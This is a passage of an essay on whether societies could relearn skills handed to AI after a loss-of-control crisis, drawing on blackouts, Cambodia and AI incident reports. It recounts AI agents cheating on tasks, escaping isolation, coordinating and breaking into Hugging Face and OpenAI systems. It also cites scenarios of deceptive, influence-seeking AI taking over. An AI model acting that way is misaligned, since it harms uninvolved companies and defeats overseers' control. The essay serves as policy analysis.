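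| Years | qualifying as an air traffic controller | an AI gains power before it attacks, in the scenario *AI 2027* |
| A decade or more | finishing a French reactor | gradual disempowerment |

In the spring of 2020, Sophiahemmet, a university college in Stockholm, gave laid-off airline cabin crew a three-day hospital course so that nurses could spend more time on the sickest patients.

In the darker of the two endings of the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), an AI that has deceived its makers runs more and more of the economy for over two years, then kills most people within hours. A crisis can therefore develop slowly before it suddenly turns deadly. The people in this scenario had time to relearn many skills before the attack but saw no reason to.

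### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research later investigated what happened (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). On 8 July, agents that should have been isolated from one another set up a message board, which about 1,200 of them eventually used. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They thought they might find clues about the scoring at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

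Early on Saturday 11 July, an AI agent found an opening in Hugging Face's systems. About 11 hours later, another agent was running its own programs inside them, and by the next morning the agents had spread much further. About 700 agents took part in all. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes this as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish by themselves.

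People may not have stopped the main part of the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all 11 that the investigators ranked as the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them but do not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. It later changed its alerts so that serious ones would reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests the weekend had slowed its response.

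According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company noticed suspicious activity on its network on 19 July and connected it with Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI therefore took nine days from the start of the attack to learn that its own agents were responsible, and in the meantime some of them had broken into its systems as well.

Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, and nobody had to take over work from an AI that had stopped. The incident is therefore evidence about how quickly agents can act and how long people may take to notice, but not direct evidence about relearning.

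### Restarting the Spanish and Portuguese grids

The blackout of 28 April 2025 forced people to restore a vital service from a complete shutdown, though it had nothing to do with AI. Shortly after half past twelve, the voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high and power stations disconnected one after another. The mainland grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within about half a minute, and control-room staff could do almost nothing in that time.

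They did much better afterwards. Engineers started hydroelectric stations that can run without outside power, drew electricity from France and Morocco, and reconnected the grid area by area. By about four the next morning, Spain's transmission network was working again. Hospitals had switched to their generators, but many mobile phone masts stopped working when their batteries ran out.

The grid companies could restore power in about 16 hours because they had written restart plans in advance and employed people who understood them. A country whose engineers had to learn this work during the blackout would have waited much longer, probably without working phones or computers to help them learn.

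### Why only practised skills may count

The case against relying on relearning in a fast crisis comes down to a sum. Let *W* be the warning time before the crisis, *C* the length of the crisis, *d* the time people take to decide to start training, and *R* the time the training takes. People finish their training before the crisis ends only if:

$$W + C > d + R$$

If there were no warning and *C* were two days, as at Hugging Face, even the three-day hospital course would take too long, and a shortened two-year course for controllers would be no use. Only people who already had the skills when the crisis began could do useful work. On this view, a government should keep 500 people in practice rather than plan to train 50,000 in an emergency.

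This is right about what people can do during the crisis itself, but they may need their skills for much longer. Criminals disabled Norsk Hydro's computers in one night, and most of the company then worked without them for six to eight weeks. Operators who had shut down an AI for acting against their wishes would find the decision to restart harder than Hydro did, because they could not do it safely until they understood why the AI had acted that way. That might take months or years. The calculation should therefore use the time people have to manage without the AI. By that measure, relearning can matter even when the crisis lasts a weekend.

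Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control of an AI would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be impossible. For the second group, he recommends investing immediately in resilience to limit what an AI could attack. Relearning is useful mainly in the first group, where people could regain control and would then need to recover. Skills that people already have may help in both, since an AI has less power over a waterworks that staff can run by hand.

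### Warnings before the crisis

A fast-moving crisis may still come with warnings, and OpenAI had several. Around 26 May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after a system had failed under the agents' heavy use, investigators found that somebody had taken control of it. OpenAI took the system offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not grasped how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signs could have led to an earlier response.

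The first of those signs came 46 days before the attack, which is long enough to teach a beginner a narrow task. But OpenAI did not decide that it had an emergency during those 46 days. In the sum above, *d* was as large as *W*, so the warning added no time. OpenAI's staff were specialists watching their own system, and a health ministry waiting for a reason to start retraining nurses would probably be slower.

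Warnings would be more useful if governments decided in advance which ones should start the training, which they have not yet done. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs.

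The number of warnings is also hard to predict. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident was "a major warning shot" and might be the last. Jackson (2026) writes in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. Frequent incidents would give people more practice in coping without AI, but officials might also learn to ignore alarms. If Cotra is right, the warning period has already begun, and relearning should start now.

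People can also start relearning without waiting for a specific warning. The US Naval Academy had stopped teaching navigation by the stars but resumed in 2015, partly because of fears that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. The Navy still had books, sextants and some people who knew the method. Teaching the basics to officers already in training was a small addition to their training, and the Navy could keep using satellites. An employer could do the same with work it has delegated to AI, if it started while someone could still teach that work.

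### A few essential services first

In the first week, people would need to replace whatever AI does to provide water, power, food, medical care and some means of paying for things. They could wait for most of the rest, as many American air travellers had to in 1981.

The number of people needed for this can be small. Suppose AI runs a city's water supply, and the engineers think they could keep safe water flowing by working ten control posts by hand. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 people who each work 40 hours. Ten posts take 42 people, or perhaps 60 allowing for illness and holidays. The water company could give 60 people a few days of practice every year at a modest cost. If it waited until the AI had failed, the city would have to rely on stored water for the few days they spent practicing.

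This arrangement works only if the posts still have controls that a person can operate, the power stays on, and the treatment chemicals arrive. The last two are much less certain if other industries have lost their AI on the same day.

### Falling back on another AI

People who lose one AI system may be able to use another, as happened at Hugging Face. The attack left a log of more than 17,000 events, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents analysed it in hours, when such work usually takes days. That is plausible, because an analyst who took 30 seconds over each event would need about 142 hours to read them all. Six analysts working 12 hours a day would have needed two days, and most of the attackers had gone by then.

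Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. It advises other companies to have such a model tested and ready before they need one.

Switching models took far less time than training people would have, so a failure at one AI company may not require people to relearn much. However, they must be able to trust the replacement model. Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand very long transcripts and too little time to read them, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. The investigators saw no sign of lying, but they could not rule it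 out and doubted that they would have noticed it.

Someone who mistrusted every available model would have to rely on people again. Even with a model they mostly trusted, they would need experts to check its work. Checking takes fewer people than doing the work, but each checker has to be skilled, and beginners with a few weeks of training would not be.

### A slow crisis and a moving target

Gradual disempowerment would take years or decades, which is long enough to train people for any profession and to rebuild some industries. But people would lack a reason to start, because AI would still be doing the work well. They would also be trying to catch up with AI that keeps improving.

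METR measures that improvement by a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled human would take, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that it doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are largely software. The best public models have reached about 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the trend held, the growth during a two-year training course would be:

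$$2^{24/3.6} \approx 100$$

The earlier trend was slower, with the horizon doubling every 196 days between 2019 and 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The table applies both this rate and the new one to the present horizon of 27 hours, along with rates 10 per cent above and below the new one. A working week is 40 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years |
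|---|---|---|
| 3.2 months | 170-fold | over two years of full-time work |
| 3.6 months | 100-fold | about 16 months |
| 4.0 months | 67-fold | about 10 months |
| 196 days | 13-fold | about 9 weeks |

The 10 per cent margin comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which reworked the estimates to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current rate of growth that would shift the dates by only about four months.

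Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that AI does much worse on real work than METR's chart suggests. He compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with a projection based on the chart, all at a success rate of 80 per cent. The projection was 26.7 hours, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, implying horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly than the projection. This is a good reason not to treat METR's horizon as the length of project a company could safely hand over to AI. It is weaker evidence about how much people will depend on AI, since a company can delegate a year's work in 12-minute pieces.

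How much this growth matters for relearning depends on whether the AI is still running. If people have switched it off, a trainee starting a two-year course has a fixed target, the work society needed done on the day of the shutdown. If it is still running, the job she trained for may have become a small step in a larger task that the AI does alone by the time she finishes.

Longer tasks would also make an interruption harder to deal with. When an AI works for an hour at a time, its users see the result every hour and know roughly where a project stands. If it had done the equivalent of a year's work without anyone checking, a skilled person would first have to work out what it had done. AccComp's accountants had this problem with a program that only calculated depreciation.

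### Emergency plans for loss of control

Planners have paid much more attention to stopping an AI than to managing without it. Somani and colleagues make recommendations on detecting a loss of control, escalating the response and containing the system. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. None of their headline recommendations covers how a hospital or power company would operate after the AI had been cut off, which an official would need to know before deciding whether to do it.

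The Future Society, a policy organization, points out that California, New York and the European Union all require companies to report AI incidents, but the United States has no federal plan for what to do when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

China has gone further, at least in its written plans. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Planning for an earthquake normally includes keeping water and hospitals going, so officials could extend existing arrangements to AI incidents, but the listing doesn't mean that they have.

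Jackson comes closer to the question of running services, because he wants resilience, as well as prevention, to be a core part of national AI strategy. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act could also help. Since January 2025, it has required banks and insurers to have tested exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions. But a bank can meet this requirement by planning to move to another supplier. If that supplier also uses AI, the bank could comply without employing anyone who could do the work by hand.

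Exercises are one way to find such gaps. In RAND's Day After AGI series, participants play senior American officials who must recommend a response to an AI crisis. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) These games can show what officials would decide, but the officials could easily order a shutdown because they wrongly assumed the water company would cope. The company could test this by turning off its AI for a day, with engineers ready to turn it back on, and timing how long its staff took to get the pumps under control.

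## When every sector delegates at once

Practised staff can't keep a city's water running for long if the water company's suppliers have lost their AI too. In every recovery described so far, people could still rely on some outside suppliers or systems that worked. AccComp could hire the vendor of its old program, and the Barrow shipyard could borrow designers from Electric Boat. Cuba bought its bicycles from China and much of its food abroad. American shipyards drew on a working steel and machine industry, and Norsk Hydro's customers sent their orders again over phone networks that the attack hadn't touched. The engineers who restarted the Spanish grid took power from France and Morocco.

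The recovery times in those cases therefore show how fast one sector or country can relearn while others help. If AI did most of the skilled work everywhere and then became unavailable, the helpers would have to relearn too.

### Relearning without working suppliers

Suppose an industrial country depends on three sectors: one trains workers, one makes tools and one supplies parts. Each needs the other two. With both of the others in full working order, a sector regains half of its missing skill every year. If the others are working at only 20 per cent of their strength, it regains a fifth as much, because courses are short of teachers and machines arrive late. With skill *S* and the strength of the available help *K* both measured from 0 to 1, next year's skill is:

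$$S_{\text{next}} = S + 0.5\,K\,(1-S)$$

When all three sectors have sunk to the same skill level and nobody outside can help, *K* equals *S*. The table gives the first year in which a sector has at least half of its skill back, and the first year in which it has at least nine-tenths back.

| Help available | Starting from 10% of full skill | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| The other two sectors are intact | 1 year, 4 years | 1 year, 4 years |
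| Foreigners do the other sectors' work at half strength | 3 years, 6 years | 3 years, 7 years |
| None: all three relearn together | 5 years, 9 years | 11 years, 15 years |

How much skill a sector has left hardly affects how fast it relearns when it has intact helpers, but matters a great deal when it doesn't. Without such helpers, three sectors that start with 1 per cent of their skill need six years to reach 10 per cent. Relearning also starts slowly in Park and colleagues' model, because people in it learn mainly from the skill that remains.

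The numbers are invented, and in a real recovery toolmakers could start with cruder tools instead of waiting for good ones. The middle row is still encouraging because even half-strength outside help removes most of the delay.

### Cambodia after 1979

Cambodia came closer than any other modern country to losing its skilled people in every profession at once. The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement that ruled from April 1975 to January 1979, closed the schools and markets, forced nearly everyone onto collective farms or into the army, and singled out educated people for execution. *Basic Education in Cambodia* (Dy and Ninomiya, 2003) reports that about two million of some seven million Cambodians died.

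*Evolution of policies on human resources for health* (Witter, Bertone and colleagues, 2017) reports that 25 of 450 doctors survived and stayed in the country, along with 26 pharmacists and 28 dentists. Of the 3,400 medical students, 728 came back in 1979. *Strengthening Faculty Development through Regional and Global Collaboration* puts the surviving doctors at fewer than 45, but that total includes 20 who had fled abroad, so the two figures agree.

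Estimates for teachers vary more. *Education Under Occupation* (Clayton, 1999) cites an estimate that the Khmer Rouge killed 75 per cent of teachers, professors and educational administrators and destroyed 90 per cent of school buildings. Im Sethy, a teacher who later became education minister, said only 15 per cent of teachers and other intellectuals survived, according to *minister touts school gains* in The Phnom Penh Post. Figures for engineers are scarcer, but Dy and Ninomiya put the loss of educated people, including those who went into exile, at almost three-quarters.

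Vietnam invaded Cambodia at the end of 1978, drove out the Khmer Rouge and installed a new government, which told the more educated to teach the less educated. The government recruited anyone who could read, including ox-cart drivers on their way back to the capital, and teachers needed no licence. An official who had worked on the programme told Dy and Ninomiya that "we didn't care about quality". Teachers held classes in temples, under houses and under trees.

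The professions also competed for the same few people. VVOB, a Belgian development organization, describes a woman with two years of medical school who became a teacher in 1979 without training, and later trained other teachers. Her work helped the schools, but it left Cambodia with one fewer future doctor. Northern Uganda had a similar problem after its own civil war. An official in Amuru district told Witter and colleagues that the district's only doctor had become an administrator.

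Higher education depended on foreigners, as Clayton's account of the main institutes shows:

| Institute | Opened | Foreign teachers | Cambodians replaced them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, dentistry and pharmacy | December 1979 | 10–20 Vietnamese | by 1983 |
| Teacher training | July 1980 | about 40 Vietnamese | by 1987 |
| Engineering | September 1981 | about 56 Soviet | not by 1989 |
| Economics | September 1984 | 35–40 Vietnamese | partly by 1989 |
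| Agriculture | January 1985 | about 56 Soviet | not by 1989 |

Medicine and teacher training probably replaced their foreign staff first because they could start with students who had been partly trained before 1975. The engineering institute opened later, and the Cambodians it sent to the Soviet Union for advanced study had not yet come back to teach. Many students also had to learn a foreign language before they could start professional training. Soviet aid supplied much of the teaching material, and JICA, the Japanese aid agency, notes that secondary and higher education used Russian.

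Vietnam's political aims shaped this help. It wanted a communist ally, and its advisers ranked political training above technical training in a policy paper. The United States, its Western allies and China opposed the occupation and withheld development aid, so Cambodia received help from only one side of the Cold War. When Clayton asked a Cambodian educator whether the country could have rebuilt higher education alone, the educator said flatly that it could not.

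### When numbers and quality recovered

Cambodia's schools filled quickly. Primary enrolment was about 900,000 in 1980, not far below the million or so of the late 1960s, and reached 1.3 million in 1989. Lower secondary enrolment rose from 4,800 to 240,000 over the same years, according to Out's *Strategies and Policies for Basic Education in Cambodia*.

By 1990 the institutes had trained 977 doctors, dentists and pharmacists; 2,196 senior secondary teachers; and 474 technical engineers. Another 2,650 Cambodians had completed degrees abroad. The country probably had more doctors by then than in 1975, although the published total also includes dentists and pharmacists.

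Quality took much longer. Health officials told Witter and colleagues that training in the early 1990s still aimed at filling gaps and that standards remained low. *A Comprehensive Framework for Human Resources for Health System Development* reports that a 1993 survey found 22,000 health workers of varying ability, almost none of them registered. Foreign donors began to put quality ahead of numbers only in the mid-1990s. Specialists came later still. *Mental health services in Cambodia* describes how foreign partners helped to train 26 psychiatrists between 1994 and 2004, and how a Cambodian university took over the training in 2005.

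Cambodia's school enrolment ratio in 1998–99 was about 90 per cent in primary but only 23 per cent in lower secondary. Ten years later, the head of a network of education charities told The Phnom Penh Post that the country's schools had improved but still lagged behind those of Thailand and Vietnam.

Cambodia today has 1.1 doctors per 10,000 people, against a regional average of 7.7. Before the Khmer Rouge, it had 450 doctors for seven million people, or about 0.6 per 10,000, so their rule does not explain the whole gap. Cambodia has passed its former level but remains far behind its neighbours, which kept training doctors while it was starting again.

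Cambodia had usable teaching within a year and roughly its old numbers within about a decade, but quality stayed poor for at least 15 years. That is slow, but much faster than the centuries Park and colleagues predicted.

### How far Cambodia resembles a world without AI

The most important difference between Cambodia's loss and a worldwide one is that Vietnam and the Soviet Union still had doctors and engineers. If every country had delegated the same work to AI, none could send 56 professors. In the three-sector example, Cambodia belongs in the middle row and a worldwide loss in the bottom one.

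Cambodia also depended less on skilled work to survive. Most people grew rice and could keep doing so without engineers. A modern city would be in trouble within days if nobody could run its water supply, so it could not wait a decade for competent staff.

Other differences would help an AI-dependent country relearn faster than Cambodia did. Delegation leaves people alive and their books and buildings intact, whereas Cambodian survivors were hungry and bereaved, and civil war continued into the late 1990s. Many surviving educators fled to the border even after 1979, according to DC-Cam's *Teaching Genocide in Cambodia*. An accountant who has relied on AI for ten years is in a far better position to teach than they were.

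Cambodia's experience therefore suggests, reassuringly, that a country needs few experts to begin again if people abroad can help, but we can't use it to predict what happens when no one abroad can.

### Automated systems that fail together

Even if every sector delegated its work to AI, society would lose all of that work at once only if something disabled many AI systems together. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes one way this could happen, called a correlated automation failure. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that developers keep whatever performs well in training, and that a system that seeks influence would perform well because good results are how it gains influence. Developers might therefore produce such systems without being able to tell them from honest ones.

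At first these systems would behave, since misbehaving would get them shut down. But as people came to depend on more automation, they would eventually be unable to recover if much of it failed at once. After that, the systems would have less reason to cooperate. Christiano expects widespread failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would fail, and the disruption would put others into situations they were never trained for, causing them to fail too. Frightened people would make further mistakes. He finds it hard to see how unaided humans could withstand this without a large and expensive effort to reduce their dependence beforehand.

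In this argument, the danger point depends on how well people could recover, so keeping skills in practice would push it further away, even if nobody ever had to rely on them. But the benefit has limits. A reader who commented on the essay pointed out that armies would also be automated by then, and that losing control of its army would harm a country more than a shortage of skilled workers such as accountants.

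Nobody has seen a failure of this kind. In the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of agents acted together without permission, but no essential service stopped.

Systems can also fail together by accident. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks. Most organizations recovered within days, because technicians could restart each machine and delete the bad file by hand. If many companies relied on one AI model for ordinary work and technical support, a flaw in that model could disable both.

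### From lost skill to lost bargaining power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over society without any sudden failure. It claims that economies and governments serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can strike, refuse orders or rebel, so those in power have to take some account of their wishes. If AI does the work, collects the revenue and staffs the police, those in power no longer have that reason to serve people, even if people still vote.

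Their nearest existing example is the rentier state, a government funded by oil or similar income. Because it depends less on taxing its citizens, it has less reason to listen to them.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why the loss could spread from one sector to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs, and the government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. That solves the economic problem but leaves people dependent on a government that no longer needs them. Meanwhile, companies that profit from AI can spend money to shape laws and public opinion.

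In anticipatory disinvestment, people who expect AI to take over a profession stop training for it before AI can do the work, and the resulting shortage gives employers another reason to automate. Jedlička discusses a similar mechanism, the self-fulfilling prophecy, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. He expects public resistance to work in the opposite direction.

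But the conclusion doesn't seem to depend on lost skill. Suppose a country's workers produce 100 units a year, and its rulers could get only 20 without them. In a general strike, the rulers would lose 80 units. If AI could produce 95 without any workers, they would lose only 5, however skilled the strikers were.

The American air traffic controllers who went on strike in 1981 were in roughly this position. They had lost none of their skill, but the government could keep most planes flying without them, and they lost the strike and their jobs. Citizens of oil states can also lose influence without forgetting any skills. People's influence depends on whether those in power can do without them, and AI could make that possible while everyone was still fully trained.

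Lost skill matters more for whether people could undo the change. Strikers who could produce 60 units for themselves without AI could hold out a long time, but if they had forgotten how and could produce only 10, they would soon have to give in. Voters who wanted to restrict AI would face a drop in income if they could still do the work themselves, and a shortage of food or medicine if they couldn't.

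Christiano said in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other way of getting it done, and the AI workers could also stop them from taking it back. Relearning the skills would remove only the first obstacle. Kulveit and colleagues therefore have a good case that people could lose influence without losing skill, but their claim that the loss of influence would be effectively irreversible is stronger if people have lost the skills too.

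### How widely AI is used now

The case against all this is that the world is nowhere near delegating everything, and may not get there for a long time. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, then both at Princeton, made the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the slower process in which people adopt the products and reorganize their work. Factory owners who bought electric motors in the late nineteenth century, for example, gained little at first because they put one large motor where the steam engine had been. The big gains came decades later, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

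According to Prospect, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform most fields, partly because mistakes are dangerous. Hospital tools for predicting sepsis have often failed in real use, and driverless cars took longer than expected because so many unusual things happen on roads. They also say, according to Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence*, that many systems in use still rely on decades-old statistical methods.

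If they are right, many sectors will still have people practicing their skills after other sectors have stopped. An organization that loses its AI could also go back to its previous software. A bank, for example, would have to relearn how it worked in 2020, which is much easier than going back to paper ledgers, as long as it has kept the old programs and someone who can run them.

Adoption figures support them more on how deeply people use AI than on how many people use it. More than a billion people now use it. In an August 2025 survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, about 55 per cent of American adults said they used generative AI, but workers used it in under 6 per cent of all working hours. About 18 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau around the start of 2026 that they used AI. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that a quarter of working-age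 people in richer countries used generative AI, compared with about 14 per cent in poorer ones.

Working hours are the best of these measures for judging lost skill, and a person who uses AI for 6 per cent of the week still gets plenty of practice. But most of these figures describe 2025, and AI has improved a lot since. Driverless cars have also advanced, and Waymo's now give more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune.

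The slow-diffusion argument depends on people having to work out how to use AI in each field. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, expects AI to take over that job too. If an AI agent could study a company and reorganize its work, adoption might take months instead of decades. The company would also no longer need the employee who understood both the work and the AI, the obvious person to lead a recovery.

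Uneven adoption is also less reassuring if the sectors that help others recover are among the first to delegate. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, reports that 20 per cent of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025. The share was about 63 per cent in information and communication and 40 per cent in professional, scientific and technical services, but only about 10 per cent in construction. Organizations usually call software firms, engineers and consultants when they can't do something themselves, as AccComp did. A builder who has never used AI could keep laying bricks through a long outage, but he couldn't repair a hospital's records system or teach anyone else to.
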